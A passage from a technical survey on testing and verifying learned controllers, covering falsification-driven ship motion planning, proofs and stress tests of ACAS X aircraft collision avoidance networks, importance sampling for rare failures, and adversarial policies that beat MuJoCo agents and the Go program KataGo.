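Reinforcement learning can also train a controller on the counterexamples. VESPA uses counterexamples from failed proofs. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues, 2025) uses ones found by searching a simulator to train a neural network that steers a ship past another ship. The rules determine which ship must give way. Once an encounter has lasted a minute, that ship must turn by at least 20 degrees within 75 seconds and be off its collision course within 150 seconds.

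In each round of training, a search looks for movements of the other ship that make the current controller break a rule. The other ship must obey the rules too, so that its reckless sailing cannot force the controller into a violation. The search produces 16 scenarios per round, with up to 320 attempts at each, and the controller then trains on a pool of the latest 1,024 scenarios.

The rules have the same "if A, then B" form as AT6a, so a ship that meets no other ship satisfies them automatically. Müller and colleagues therefore score the two parts separately, searching first for an encounter and only then for a violation.

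They compared three search methods, including simulated annealing, with ordinary training on random scenarios. Each controller faced 10,000 random scenarios and 10,000 that the searches had produced:

| | Ordinary training | Training with falsification |
|---|---|---|
| Random scenarios: obeys the rules in encounters | 78.3% | 89–90% |
| Random scenarios: obeys the rules, counting those without an encounter | 95.7% | 96–97% |
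| Random scenarios: reaches the goal | 75.1% | 44–47% |
| Searched scenarios: obeys the rules in encounters | 35.9% | 72–73% |

The choice of search method made little difference. The new controllers obeyed the rules much more often when they met another ship, but they had such encounters in 33% to 38% of random scenarios, up from 21%. The share of all random scenarios with a violation therefore fell only from 4.3% to about 3.5%. The ships reached their goals much less often, partly because they made larger detours. VESPA's repaired cart-pole trees also lost some of their average return.

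The large improvement on the searched scenarios needs some caution, because the new controllers had trained on the pools these scenarios came from. The random scenarios are a fairer test, and Müller and colleagues tuned the training settings for the ordinary controller, which should have favoured that controller. They do not claim that the new controllers are safe. For a guarantee, they recommend a separate safeguard that overrides any action that would break a rule.

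### When a search finds nothing

Four competition entries used up their simulations on AT1 without finding a failure, although holding the throttle open is enough to cause one. An unsuccessful search therefore does not prove that no failure exists, and it does not give a failure probability unless the inputs were sampled in a way that supports one.

Random sampling does support a bound on the failure rate. If n independent random runs all pass, one can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. The ten random searches on AT1 ran 15,000 simulations in total without finding a failure, which puts the rate below about 0.02% at that confidence level. But this bound only applies to inputs drawn in the same way, with every throttle and brake value equally likely at each control point. Real drivers don't choose inputs this way, and a driver in a hurry might well hold the throttle open for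 20 seconds. To estimate the failure rate on real roads, one would have to sample inputs in proportion to how often they occur there.

The other methods use earlier scores to choose each input, so their runs are not a random sample. If 40 of 200 simulations in a Bayesian search fail, that does not mean the system fails 20% of the time, because the inputs were chosen to cause failures. Similarly, 200 passes would not show that failures are rare. Some searches are designed instead to find the most likely failing run, which requires a model of how probable each input is.

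Bayesian optimisation can sometimes show, with a chosen probability such as 95%, that no input in the searched range causes a failure. Ghosh and colleagues prove that this conclusion holds if the cautious value m(w) − √β · s(w) is positive for every possible input. Part-X, another method in the competition, splits the input space into regions, fits a Gaussian process to each and gives probabilistic guarantees about where failures lie.

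Ghosh and colleagues' guarantee requires a known limit on how sharply the score can vary between simulated inputs. For a black-box simulator, this limit is usually an assumption. A controller that fails only in a very narrow range of inputs could violate it, and a typical search of about 200 simulations might never reveal the violation.

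## Aircraft collision avoidance, examined by proof and by search

Researchers have applied both proof and simulator search to ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X), a family of systems that detect a nearby aircraft, the intruder, and recommend how to avoid it. The US Federal Aviation Administration supported its development to replace TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), which large airliners have carried since the 1990s. ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, tells the pilot to climb, descend or level off. ACAS Xu, the version for drones, can also recommend turns.

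Both systems are designed to prevent near collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that fewer than one in ten near collisions is an actual collision.

### From a table to 45 networks

TCAS applies hand-written rules to projected flight paths. ACAS X uses a table that scores every possible recommendation, called an advisory, in each situation, and picks the advisory with the best score. For turns, seven variables describe the situation: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The five advisories are "clear of conflict" (no action needed), weak left and weak right turns at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left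 and strong right turns at 3 degrees per second.

The scores come from dynamic programming, which needs a model of how likely each next state is. The controllers are therefore not distilled decision trees, and they did not learn by trial and error. The score of advisory a in state s is

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

where R is the immediate reward, T is the probability that s′ is the next state, and the sum runs over all next states. The calculation starts at the moment of a possible collision and works backwards in time.

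Suppose a near collision subtracts 1,000 points and an alert subtracts 1. If doing nothing carries a 5% risk of a near collision and a turn removes the risk, doing nothing scores −50 on average and the turn scores −1, so the table recommends the turn. If the risk is only 0.05%, doing nothing scores −0.5 on average, so the table recommends doing nothing. Because the table allows small risks to avoid unnecessary alerts, even a perfect copy of it may not prevent every near collision.

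The ACAS Xu table was too large for certified aircraft computers. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) compressed a version with 120 million grid points, which took up more than 2 GB. Decision trees of up to 100 MB gave a different advisory than the table did at over 6% of the grid points, while a 2.4 MB neural network differed at 2%.

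To speed up the calculation, they replaced this network with 45 smaller ones, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until vertical separation is lost. In 10 million simulated encounters, the final networks had a near-collision rate of 0.0145%, compared with 0.0147% for the table.

### Proofs about single advisories

*Reluplex*, the solver that Bastani and colleagues later ran on Pong, first served to check ten properties of these 45 networks. Each property concerns a single advisory:

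| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 |
| 2. In similar situations, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 |
| 3 and 4. If the intruder is directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" | 42 each | Proved |
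| 5. If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| 7. With a large vertical separation, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer in time |
| 8. With a large vertical separation and a previous "weak left", the advisory is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated |

The other three properties also hold on the one network checked for each. Property 1 alone took about 110 hours of computing.

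The developers accepted the violations of property 2 because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The violation of property 8 was more serious. The network had miscopied the table, which gives a different advisory there, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The solver used for the proofs relies on rounded arithmetic, and its checks on rounding errors do not guarantee that every "proved" verdict is correct.

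Researchers still use the same networks as a benchmark. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) calculates bounds on the probability that a random input violates property 2, instead of determining whether any violation exists. However, it describes the property differently, as requiring that the chosen advisory not be "clear of conflict".

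Properties 3 and 4 each check a single step. They guarantee that the network recommends a turn when the intruder is directly ahead, but not that the turn comes early enough or that the next advisory continues it.

### Following encounters forwards

In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) proved closed-loop properties for two simpler open-source systems, HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS. They divided the state space into small cells and used a network verifier to find every advisory that could occur in each cell. They then calculated which cells the aircraft could reach one second later and repeated this until the set of reachable cells stopped changing.

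The proof for HorizontalCAS assumes fixed speeds of 200 feet per second for the aircraft with the system and 185 for the intruder. It shows that the two aircraft stay at least 1,046 feet apart when they are at the same altitude, over unlimited time. Finding the possible advisories for 74 million cells took 227 hours of processor time.

The proof assumed exact turn rates and an intruder that flies straight. When Julian and Kochenderfer allowed slightly different turn rates, the verifier reported a possible near collision, which may have been spurious. They then reduced the penalty for alerts in the table and retrained the networks. The new networks alerted more often, and the proof held for turn rates that varied by up to 0.2 degrees per second. When both aircraft flew at the same speed, the verifier could not prove safety.

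The attempted proofs also exposed a design problem. With a pilot delay of up to three seconds, VerticalCAS could advise a descent while the pilot was still following an earlier advisory to climb. The aircraft then passed through the intruder's altitude, the system reversed its advisory, and the cycle could repeat. A rule against second reversals fixed this, and the verifier then proved the system safe even with the delay.

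### Working backwards from the collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the original ACAS Xu networks over their full range of speeds, up to 1,200 feet per second. They worked backwards from near collisions because there are far fewer near-collision states than possible starting states. The system operates within about 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) of the intruder, and a circle of that radius has nearly 15,000 times the area of the near-collision circle.

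They also rounded the state to a grid before passing it to the network, which they call quantisation. Their coarsest grid had steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. The verifier could then find the advisory for every state in a grid cell by running the network once, without analysing its internal units. The method has five steps:

1. Divide all near-collision states into small pieces.
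2. For each piece, assume one of the five advisories was in force and calculate exactly where the aircraft were one second earlier.
3. Round these earlier states to the grid, run the networks on them, and keep only the states that really lead to the assumed advisory.
4. Repeat from step 2 until no earlier states remain or the aircraft are out of range of each other. If they are out of range, a complete run leads from a normal start to a near collision.
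5. Replay this run without rounding. If the near collision disappears, use a finer grid and try again.

Suppose the assumed advisory is "weak left", and the aircraft could have been in nine grid cells a second earlier. If the networks output "weak left" for eight of them, the search continues from those eight and drops the ninth.

The assumptions all favour the system. The intruder flies straight at a constant speed, the drone follows every advisory immediately and exactly, and the sensors make no errors. The coarsest grid gave 1,267,200 pieces to check. On a server with 128 virtual processors, Bak and Tran usually found a counterexample in under a minute, and replaying it on the original networks confirmed the near collision.

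They describe four confirmed counterexamples in detail:

| Drone's speed (feet per second) | Intruder's speed (feet per second) | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | The drone turns as soon as the intruder is in range, but a near collision still occurs |
| 114 | 1,100 | The drone is already moving away from the intruder's path, and the system turns it back |
| 964 | 1,198 | The drone keeps turning right until the aircraft are 498.5 feet apart |
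| 111 | 390 | The advisory switches from weak left to strong right seconds before the near collision |

The first near collision was avoidable. When the turn began, the drone was about 6,200 feet from the intruder's path. At its speed, a continuous strong turn would have kept it in a circle about 5,400 feet wide, so it would not have come within 500 feet of that path.

The second case is more worrying because the system caused the near collision. If both aircraft had kept their original courses, they would have passed about 4,300 feet apart. Bak and Tran point out that a low average collision rate can hide such cases, because the system may prevent many more collisions than it causes.

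The fourth case suggests a technical fault. The direction straight behind the drone can be written as either −180 or 180 degrees, so when the intruder crosses directly behind, the network's input jumps from one end of its range to the other, although the aircraft have barely moved. The advisory changed at exactly that moment.

### What the backward method could prove

Bak and Tran then looked for a narrower range in which the system was safe. They proved that no near collision occurs for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, though few drones fly this fast. The proof took 32 minutes and 3.7 million cases. When they tried speeds of 950 to 1,000 feet per second, they found the third counterexample.

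The proof covers networks that receive rounded inputs, not the original networks. An engineer could make the proof apply by building the rounding into the drone's software. The method also checks for near collisions only once per second. Two aircraft flying head-on at 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second get 2,200 feet closer in that time, so they could cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone between two checks. Bak and Tran suggest using continuous-time methods to cover the time between checks.

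For the fixed speeds in HorizontalCAS, their method proved the larger ACAS Xu networks safe in 61 seconds on 128 processors. That is at most about two hours of processor time, compared with 227 hours for the earlier method. However, the faster result is weaker, because Julian and Kochenderfer's proof covers the networks without rounding.

Random simulation also found some failures, but not the more unusual ones. Among 1.5 million encounters at the same altitude, with speeds drawn evenly from the full range, an average of 17 ended in a near collision. When the aircraft started at different altitudes and were closing vertically, the average fell to 0.07. In 150 million encounters at the same altitude, random simulation found no failure with an intruder slower than 928 feet per second, while the backward method found one at 390 feet per second.

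*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) analyses neural networks for vertical collision avoidance over unlimited time. In one unsafe case, the network advises a climb of at least 1,500 feet per minute, then a descent of at least 1,500 feet per minute.

*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) combines forward and backward analysis for systems with nonlinear dynamics. The backward analysis calculates two sets, one that contains every state that can lead to the target and one that contains only such states. If the target is a collision, a start state outside the first set is safe and one inside the second is a real counterexample. On the paper's benchmarks, the method clearly outperformed earlier ones. *Closing the Loop* (2026) tests another verifier on nine standard control problems, but first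 converts their continuous motion into separate time steps, which leaves the same kind of gap between checks.

### Searching for the most likely near collision

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure, whereas most falsification methods search for the run with the lowest robustness score. Likelihood matters for aircraft because a pilot can almost always cause a near collision by suddenly steering at another aircraft, and we learn little about normal flying from such a run.

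*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to prototypes of ACAS Xa, which differed from the ACAS Xu networks in giving vertical advisories. The search algorithm acts as an opponent that controls disturbances, which here are the pilots' own changes of speed, altitude and direction when they are not following an advisory. A statistical model based on US radar data gives the likelihood of each change.

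The search receives the reward

- R_E, a fixed bonus, if the run ends in a near collision;
- −d if the run ends without one, where d is the distance between the aircraft at their closest point;
- log p(x | s) at each earlier step, where p(x | s) is the likelihood of disturbance x in state s.

The distance serves the same purpose as a robustness score. Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying likelihoods, so the total reward favours likely runs. Suppose two three-step runs both end in a near collision. Each step in the first run has a likelihood of 0.1, and the steps in the second have likelihoods of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.01. The products are 0.001 and 0.0025, and the sums of logarithms are −6.9 and −6.0. The search ranks the second run higher, although it contains the least likely single step.

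The bonus for a near collision must be large enough that a run with one always scores higher than a likely but harmless run. After the search finds a near collision, it looks for a more likely one.

### Controlling a simulator through its random numbers

Lee and colleagues received ACAS Xa as a finished program whose internal state they could not see. They controlled the simulation through its random seeds, the numbers that determine each random draw. Repeating the seeds reproduces the same flight, so the search can return to any earlier moment and continue from there with different seeds.

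It explores these sequences with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations and spends more time on promising branches. At each point, it either tries a new seed or picks the existing seed x with the highest value of

Q(s, x) + c · √(log N(s) / N(s, x))

Q is the average reward after choosing x, N(s) is the number of visits to this point, and N(s, x) is the number of times the search chose x there. The constant c, which Lee and colleagues set to 100, determines how much the search favours rarely tried seeds. Suppose a point has had 100 visits. A seed averaging −250 over 50 tries has a value of about −220, while one averaging −300 over four tries has a value of about −193, so the search tries the second seed again despite its worse average.

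Lee and colleagues searched 100 two-aircraft starting situations, with 2,000 simulated runs each, and found near collisions in 18. With three aircraft, they found near collisions in 25 of 100 situations. These shares are not failure rates, because both the starting situations and the search favoured near collisions. Ordinary random simulation, given the same computing time on two-aircraft encounters, found none.

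Several failures involved the pilot's reaction time, which the simulator set to five seconds for a first advisory. In one, the system told the pilot to climb, which was the lower-risk direction at the time, just before the two aircraft crossed in altitude. By the time the pilot began to climb, the other aircraft was above.

The most useful finding was a failure involving three aircraft. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and each of the three received conflicting messages from the other two. All three then got the same vertical instruction, so they gained no vertical separation. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it. Under the model, this run was far more likely than most of the other failures the paper describes.

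These likelihoods are useful only for ranking runs, because they are probability densities, not probabilities, and they ignore how likely the starting situation was. For one of the failures, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether aircraft would ever reach the starting positions.

### Comparing ACAS X with TCAS

Lee and colleagues also searched for situations in which one system fails and the other does not. They ran two simulators with the same random seeds, one with each system. The search earned a reward for a near collision in the first simulator and lost the same amount for one in the second. They kept the ten best runs from each of 2,700 starts:

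| Fails | Does not fail | Near collisions in 27,000 runs | Starts that led to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X | TCAS | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS | ACAS X | 39 | 22 |

This agrees with larger random simulations, in which ACAS X had 17% to 54% fewer near collisions than TCAS. The counts are weak evidence by themselves, because several runs can begin from the same start. If both systems were equally likely to fail alone, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 22 would occur about 5% of the time.

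In one ACAS X failure, two aircraft approached each other vertically, each at more than 70 feet per second. With TCAS, they received no advisory and passed safely. With ACAS X, both were advised to level off, but they crossed in altitude before the pilots could respond, and a stronger advisory in the same direction brought them back together. ACAS X reduces unnecessary alerts partly by waiting longer to alert, which leaves less time to respond when aircraft climb or descend quickly. In one characteristic TCAS failure, the system issued its first advisories just as two aircraft crossed in altitude, and later reversed them. Because the pilots took time to respond, the aircraft crossed twice more and nearly collided.

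Researchers have since used adaptive stress testing on other systems, including self-driving cars and ships. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes a version in which the search chooses waypoints for another ship, within limits that keep its route realistic. An earlier version had found collisions, but this one found only near collisions, possibly in part because the routes were realistic. Adaptive stress testing is also limited by its focus on the single most likely failure. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) addresses this by training a generative model to produce many different sequences of sensor errors that lead to a crash, in proportion to how likely they are.

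### Why the two methods are hard to exchange

| | Single-advisory proofs | Backward analysis | Adaptive stress testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | ACAS Xu networks | ACAS Xu networks | ACAS Xa prototypes |
| Requires | The network's parameters | Equations of motion, and a network that can run on any chosen state | A repeatable simulator and a model of likely disturbances |
| Main result | Most checked properties hold, with some violations | Near collisions under ideal conditions, and a proof for very fast drones | Near collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft starts |
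| Cannot rule out | Failures over several steps | Failures with rounded inputs that occur between checks, or with pilot delay or a turning intruder | Any failure that the search did not find |

Backward analysis would not have worked on the ACAS Xa program that Lee and colleagues received, because its internal state was hidden and they could not calculate which earlier states led to a near collision. A more realistic model would also make the analysis much larger. With a three-second pilot delay, the verifier would have to track the last three advisories, which have 125 possible combinations for ACAS Xu. Letting the intruder turn would add more possible earlier states at every step.

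Adaptive stress testing could run on the ACAS Xu networks, but it searches for likely failures, so it would probably give low priority to some of Bak and Tran's counterexamples. For example, an intruder flying at about the speed of sound behind a very slow drone is rare in ordinary traffic, but a proof must cover this case if it lies within the system's permitted speeds.

Regulators have relied mainly on simulation and flight tests. Katz and colleagues report that the developers of ACAS Xa flew 279 scripted encounters and then tested the system for nine months in normal operations across the United States. ACAS Xa now has an international standard, which uses the table of scores rather than the neural networks.

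## Attack search on driving, humanoid and Go agents

Attack search trains or optimises an adversary to make one particular agent fail. It gives no guarantee when it finds no failure, but it works on agents far larger than any decision tree researchers have verified. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) describes proofs about decision trees, such as those by Bastani and colleagues, and simulator tests, such as those by Ghosh and colleagues, as practical only in simple environments where an adversary can vary few things. Trained adversaries have since beaten Go programs that are stronger than any human.

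### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

A well-trained agent fails so rarely that a search for failures has little data to guide it. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, tested a simulated humanoid that fell about once in 110,000 episodes. They recorded only whether it fell, with no robustness score to show how close a run had come to failure, so almost every test gave the same uninformative result.

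Their solution was to learn from earlier versions of the same agent, which had failed much more often. The method has four steps:

1. While the agent trains, record the start condition of each episode, how far training has progressed, how much random exploration the agent is using, and whether it fails.
2. Train a model on these records to predict the probability of failure. This is the failure predictor.
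3. To test the finished agent, draw many start conditions at random and pick the one with the highest predicted probability.
4. Run the agent from there. If it doesn't fail, return to step 3.

Step 3 takes little compute because the predictor runs much faster than a simulation. The start conditions come from the same distribution as in ordinary use, so any failure the search finds begins in a situation the agent could encounter in practice.

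The predictor can be wrong about the size of the risk and still be useful. If it gives two race tracks failure probabilities of 40% and 4%, while the true values for the finished agent are 0.4% and 0.04%, it still picks the more dangerous track. But the method depends on the finished agent failing in similar ways to its earlier versions. If the early versions crashed on sharp bends and the finished agent crashes only on long straights, the predictor selects the wrong tracks.

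### Tests of a car and a humanoid

The first agent drove a car in the racing simulator TORCS. The start condition was the shape of the track, and any collision with a wall counted as a failure. The second agent had to keep a humanoid standing in MuJoCo. The start condition was the position of the joints, and the agent failed if the humanoid's head dropped below a set height.

Uesato and colleagues compared the predictor with random testing and with a simple alternative that replays the start conditions of failures during training. They tested five agents per task. The table shows the median number of episodes needed to find one failure:

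| | Failure predictor | Random testing | Replay of training failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 5 | 1,000 | Replay found none |
| Humanoid | 33 | 110,000 | 10,000 |

Replay is easy to set up, but an agent may have learned to handle the replayed start conditions and still have other weaknesses. This happened with one of the five humanoid agents, so the search had to fall back on random testing.

The predictor reduced the median number of episodes needed to find a failure by a factor of 198 for the car and 3,100 for the humanoid. The speedup was smaller because training the predictor took 5 minutes for the car and 70 minutes for the humanoid. With training time included, the search found a failure 27 times as fast as random testing for the car and 61 times as fast for the humanoid, where random testing took an average of 77 hours.

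The humanoid agent had trained for about 300,000 episodes. A developer who tested it for 300,000 random episodes would have a 7% chance of seeing no failure. Most developers test for much less time than they train, so they would probably conclude that the agent never falls.

### From failures to a failure rate

Because the search favours dangerous start conditions, its runs fail more often than the agent does in ordinary use. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each failure a weight:

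estimated failure rate = (1/n) · Σ cᵢ · p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here n is the number of runs, and cᵢ is 1 if run i failed and 0 otherwise. The start condition xᵢ has probability p(xᵢ) in ordinary use and q(xᵢ) in the test.

Suppose 1% of tracks are difficult, and the agent crashes on a tenth of those and never on the others. Its true failure rate is 0.1%, so 1,000 random runs would produce about one crash. If half of the 1,000 runs use difficult tracks instead, there will be about 50 crashes. The test picks these tracks 50 times as often as they normally occur, so each crash counts as 1/50 of a crash. The 50 crashes then count as one crash in 1,000 runs, which gives an estimate of 0.1%.

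Uesato and colleagues made q(x) proportional to p(x) · √f(x), where f(x) is the predicted failure probability. If two start conditions are equally common but one has four times the predicted failure probability, the test samples it twice as often. They proved that this choice gives the most precise estimate if the predictor is exact. An inaccurate predictor makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, provided the test can sample every start condition that might cause a failure.

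Estimating the car's failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% probability, took 11,000 runs without the predictor and 750 with it. For the humanoid, the predictor reduced the number from 510,000 to 15,000. These reductions are much smaller than those for finding a single failure, because an estimate has to account for every way in which the agent fails.

Uesato and colleagues also used the estimates to choose between agents. Random testing could not rank 36 of the 50 versions of the humanoid agent because it found no failures in them. The version picked with the predictor failed less than a third as often as the one random testing would have selected.

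The main danger is that the test almost never picks some start conditions that cause failures. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage. Suppose a type of track makes up 1% of ordinary tracks, but the test picks it only once in 100,000 runs. Each crash there has a weight of 1,000. A test of 1,000 runs will usually miss these crashes and give an estimate that is too low. If one occurs, it alone raises the estimated failure rate by 100 percentage points.

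Uesato and colleagues could check for this problem because simulation took little compute. They measured the true rates with 5 million random episodes for the car and 20 million for the humanoid, and their estimates matched these rates. For other tasks, they suggest random testing alongside the predictor, which at most doubles the amount of testing needed.

Newer methods mix ordinary start conditions into the test. If a tenth of the runs use ordinary conditions, no importance weight can exceed 10. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses such a mixture to calculate a high-confidence upper limit on the failure probability over a set of start states. This is a stronger result than a search that finds no failures, but some of the start states may still fail. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies the same idea to language models with very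 low error rates.

The method matters most when each run is expensive. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) describes a controller for the Go2 robot that fails about once in 2,800 runs, so 50 ordinary trials would have less than a 2% chance of producing a failure. But a test that concentrates on dangerous situations deliberately causes many failures, and *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) warns that this may be dangerous if the failures are severe.

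### Opponents that win without playing well

Uesato and colleagues' adversary only chooses how a run starts, whereas Gleave and colleagues trained adversaries that control another player throughout the run. These adversaries could observe the actions of the agent they attacked, called the victim, but had no access to the victim's network and could influence it only through their own movements in the game.

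The victim's policy stays fixed, so from the adversary's side it is simply part of the environment:

T_adv(s, a) = T(s, a, a_v), with a_v drawn from π_v(s)

T gives the next state when the adversary takes action a and the victim takes action a_v. The victim's policy, π_v, chooses a_v, so the two-player game becomes an ordinary reinforcement learning task for the adversary. The adversary earns a positive reward for a win and a negative one for a loss or a draw.

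The victims played four games in MuJoCo:

- **You Shall Not Pass:** a humanoid runner must reach a finish line, and a blocker must stop it.
- **Kick and Defend:** one humanoid takes a penalty kick and another defends the goal.
- **Sumo Humans:** each of two humanoids tries to stay standing after the other has fallen.
- **Sumo Ants:** the same contest between four-legged robots.

An earlier project had trained the victims by self-play, in which agents improve by playing against versions of themselves or their opponents. The victims trained for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. The adversaries trained for 20 million, which took about eight hours on four processor cores.

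In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary beat the runner in 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. The adversary never stood up but lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without contact. In Kick and Defend, the adversary also won from the ground.

In the sumo game, a wrestler that falls loses immediately, so the adversary knelt in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against the other two victims, the adversary won 62% and 45% of games, less than normal opponents did.

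### Hiding the opponent from the victim

Gleave and colleagues tested whether the runner fell simply because it had never seen an opponent on the ground. They used one opponent that moved at random and another that did not move. Both won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and Sumo, so unfamiliar behaviour was not enough by itself. In Kick and Defend, the same opponents won 30% to 50% of games, which suggests that those victims were less reliable to begin with.

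In a second experiment, the runner received a fixed, typical start position instead of the opponent's real position. The table shows how often the opponent won:

| Opponent | Runner sees the opponent | Runner does not see the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Normal blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | About 1% |

The runner did worse when it couldn't see a normal blocker, as one would expect, but became almost unbeatable when it couldn't see the adversary. This is strong evidence that the adversary won through what the runner observed. If it had won by blocking, it would have beaten a runner that couldn't see it at least as easily.

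Gleave and colleagues suspected that victims are more vulnerable when the adversary controls more of their observations. The position of an opponent's joints takes 24 numbers in Sumo Humans and 15 in Sumo Ants, and the adversary won much less often in Sumo Ants. But a four-legged robot is also harder to topple than a two-legged one, whatever it observes. A better test would keep the body the same and vary only how many of the opponent's joints the victim can see.

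Training the runner further against the adversary reduced the adversary's win rate to about 10%. A runner trained only against the adversary lost its skill against a normal blocker. A runner trained against both kept most of that skill, although the normal blocker's win rate still rose from 48% to 57%.

Gleave and colleagues then repeated the attack on the repaired runners. The repair had removed one weakness, but the new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had, by tripping the runner instead of confusing it.

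Later attacks have extended the approach to games with more than two players. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents in the strategy game StarCraft II trained against a fixed group of adversaries, but this no longer protected them once the adversaries retrained and the number of adversaries changed. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches for game situations where a team of agents plays badly. It is faster than attacks that train an adversary because it doesn't need to train one.

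### A Go program stronger than any human

The simulated robots played worse than humans would, so their weaknesses might have come from poor training. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. In Go, two players take turns placing stones, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones.

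KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate the chance of winning. It combines this network with Monte Carlo tree search, which adaptive stress testing also uses. The number of visits per move measures how much KataGo searches, and about 64 are enough for superhuman play.

The adversary trained in much the same way as KataGo, with three differences:

- It played all its games against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves.
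- When its tree search reached KataGo's turn, it asked KataGo's network for the reply. This required being able to run the network on any position, but not to read its parameters.
- It began with an early, weak version of KataGo and moved to a stronger one whenever it won often enough.

The first adversary used 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's training and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. But it relied on a technicality in the scoring rules used for computer Go, under which KataGo ended games too early. After Wang and colleagues added a rule that prevented this, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

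They trained a second adversary against the protected version, using 14% as much computing as KataGo's training. It exploited a more serious weakness. KataGo misjudges large groups of its own stones that form a ring, and fails to save them from capture. It typically predicts a win with over 99% confidence until shortly before it loses the group, often until one move before. The second adversary also beat KataGo without the extra rule:

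| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

More search helps KataGo, but 10 million visits take over an hour per move even on fast consumer hardware. The last two figures are also imprecise, because a measured win rate of 72% over 50 games is consistent with a true rate between about 58% and 84%.

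The adversary is a poor Go player. It beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it loses to human amateurs. Ordinary rankings would not have predicted this, because they are based on the assumption that a stronger player beats a weaker one.

The adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs that it had never trained against. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the researchers, had much more success with the strategy after studying the adversary's games, and played without computer assistance. According to *Human games*, the project's page of game records, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a highly ranked KataGo bot and six of nine against Leela Zero with 4,096 visits. Pelrine also beat the KataGo bot after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

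### Three defences and the attacks that followed

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with the ring attack already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new network, even when the network used only 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, with about 50% more compute, it won 47% of games against the network at 4,096 visits.

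Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later networks and added two others. For each, they trained new adversaries:

| Defence | New attack | KataGo's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions, December 2023 network | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same network | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| Same network | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
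| Training on attack positions, May 2024 network | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, last adversary of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Same defence | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Same defence | Ring, separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by FAR.AI, the research institute behind it.

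**Training on attack positions.** KataGo's developers increased the share of training games that started from attack positions to a few tenths of a percent and added positions that Go players had found online. The network still lost to new versions of the ring attack and to the gift attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and misjudges the consequences. The gift adversary needed 6% as much computing as the network's training, but it became less effective when KataGo searched more.

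In each of nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained the network against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved network. The network played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general strength. At 256 visits, it soon won more than 95% of games against each adversary it had trained against, but after all nine rounds it still lost to new adversaries.

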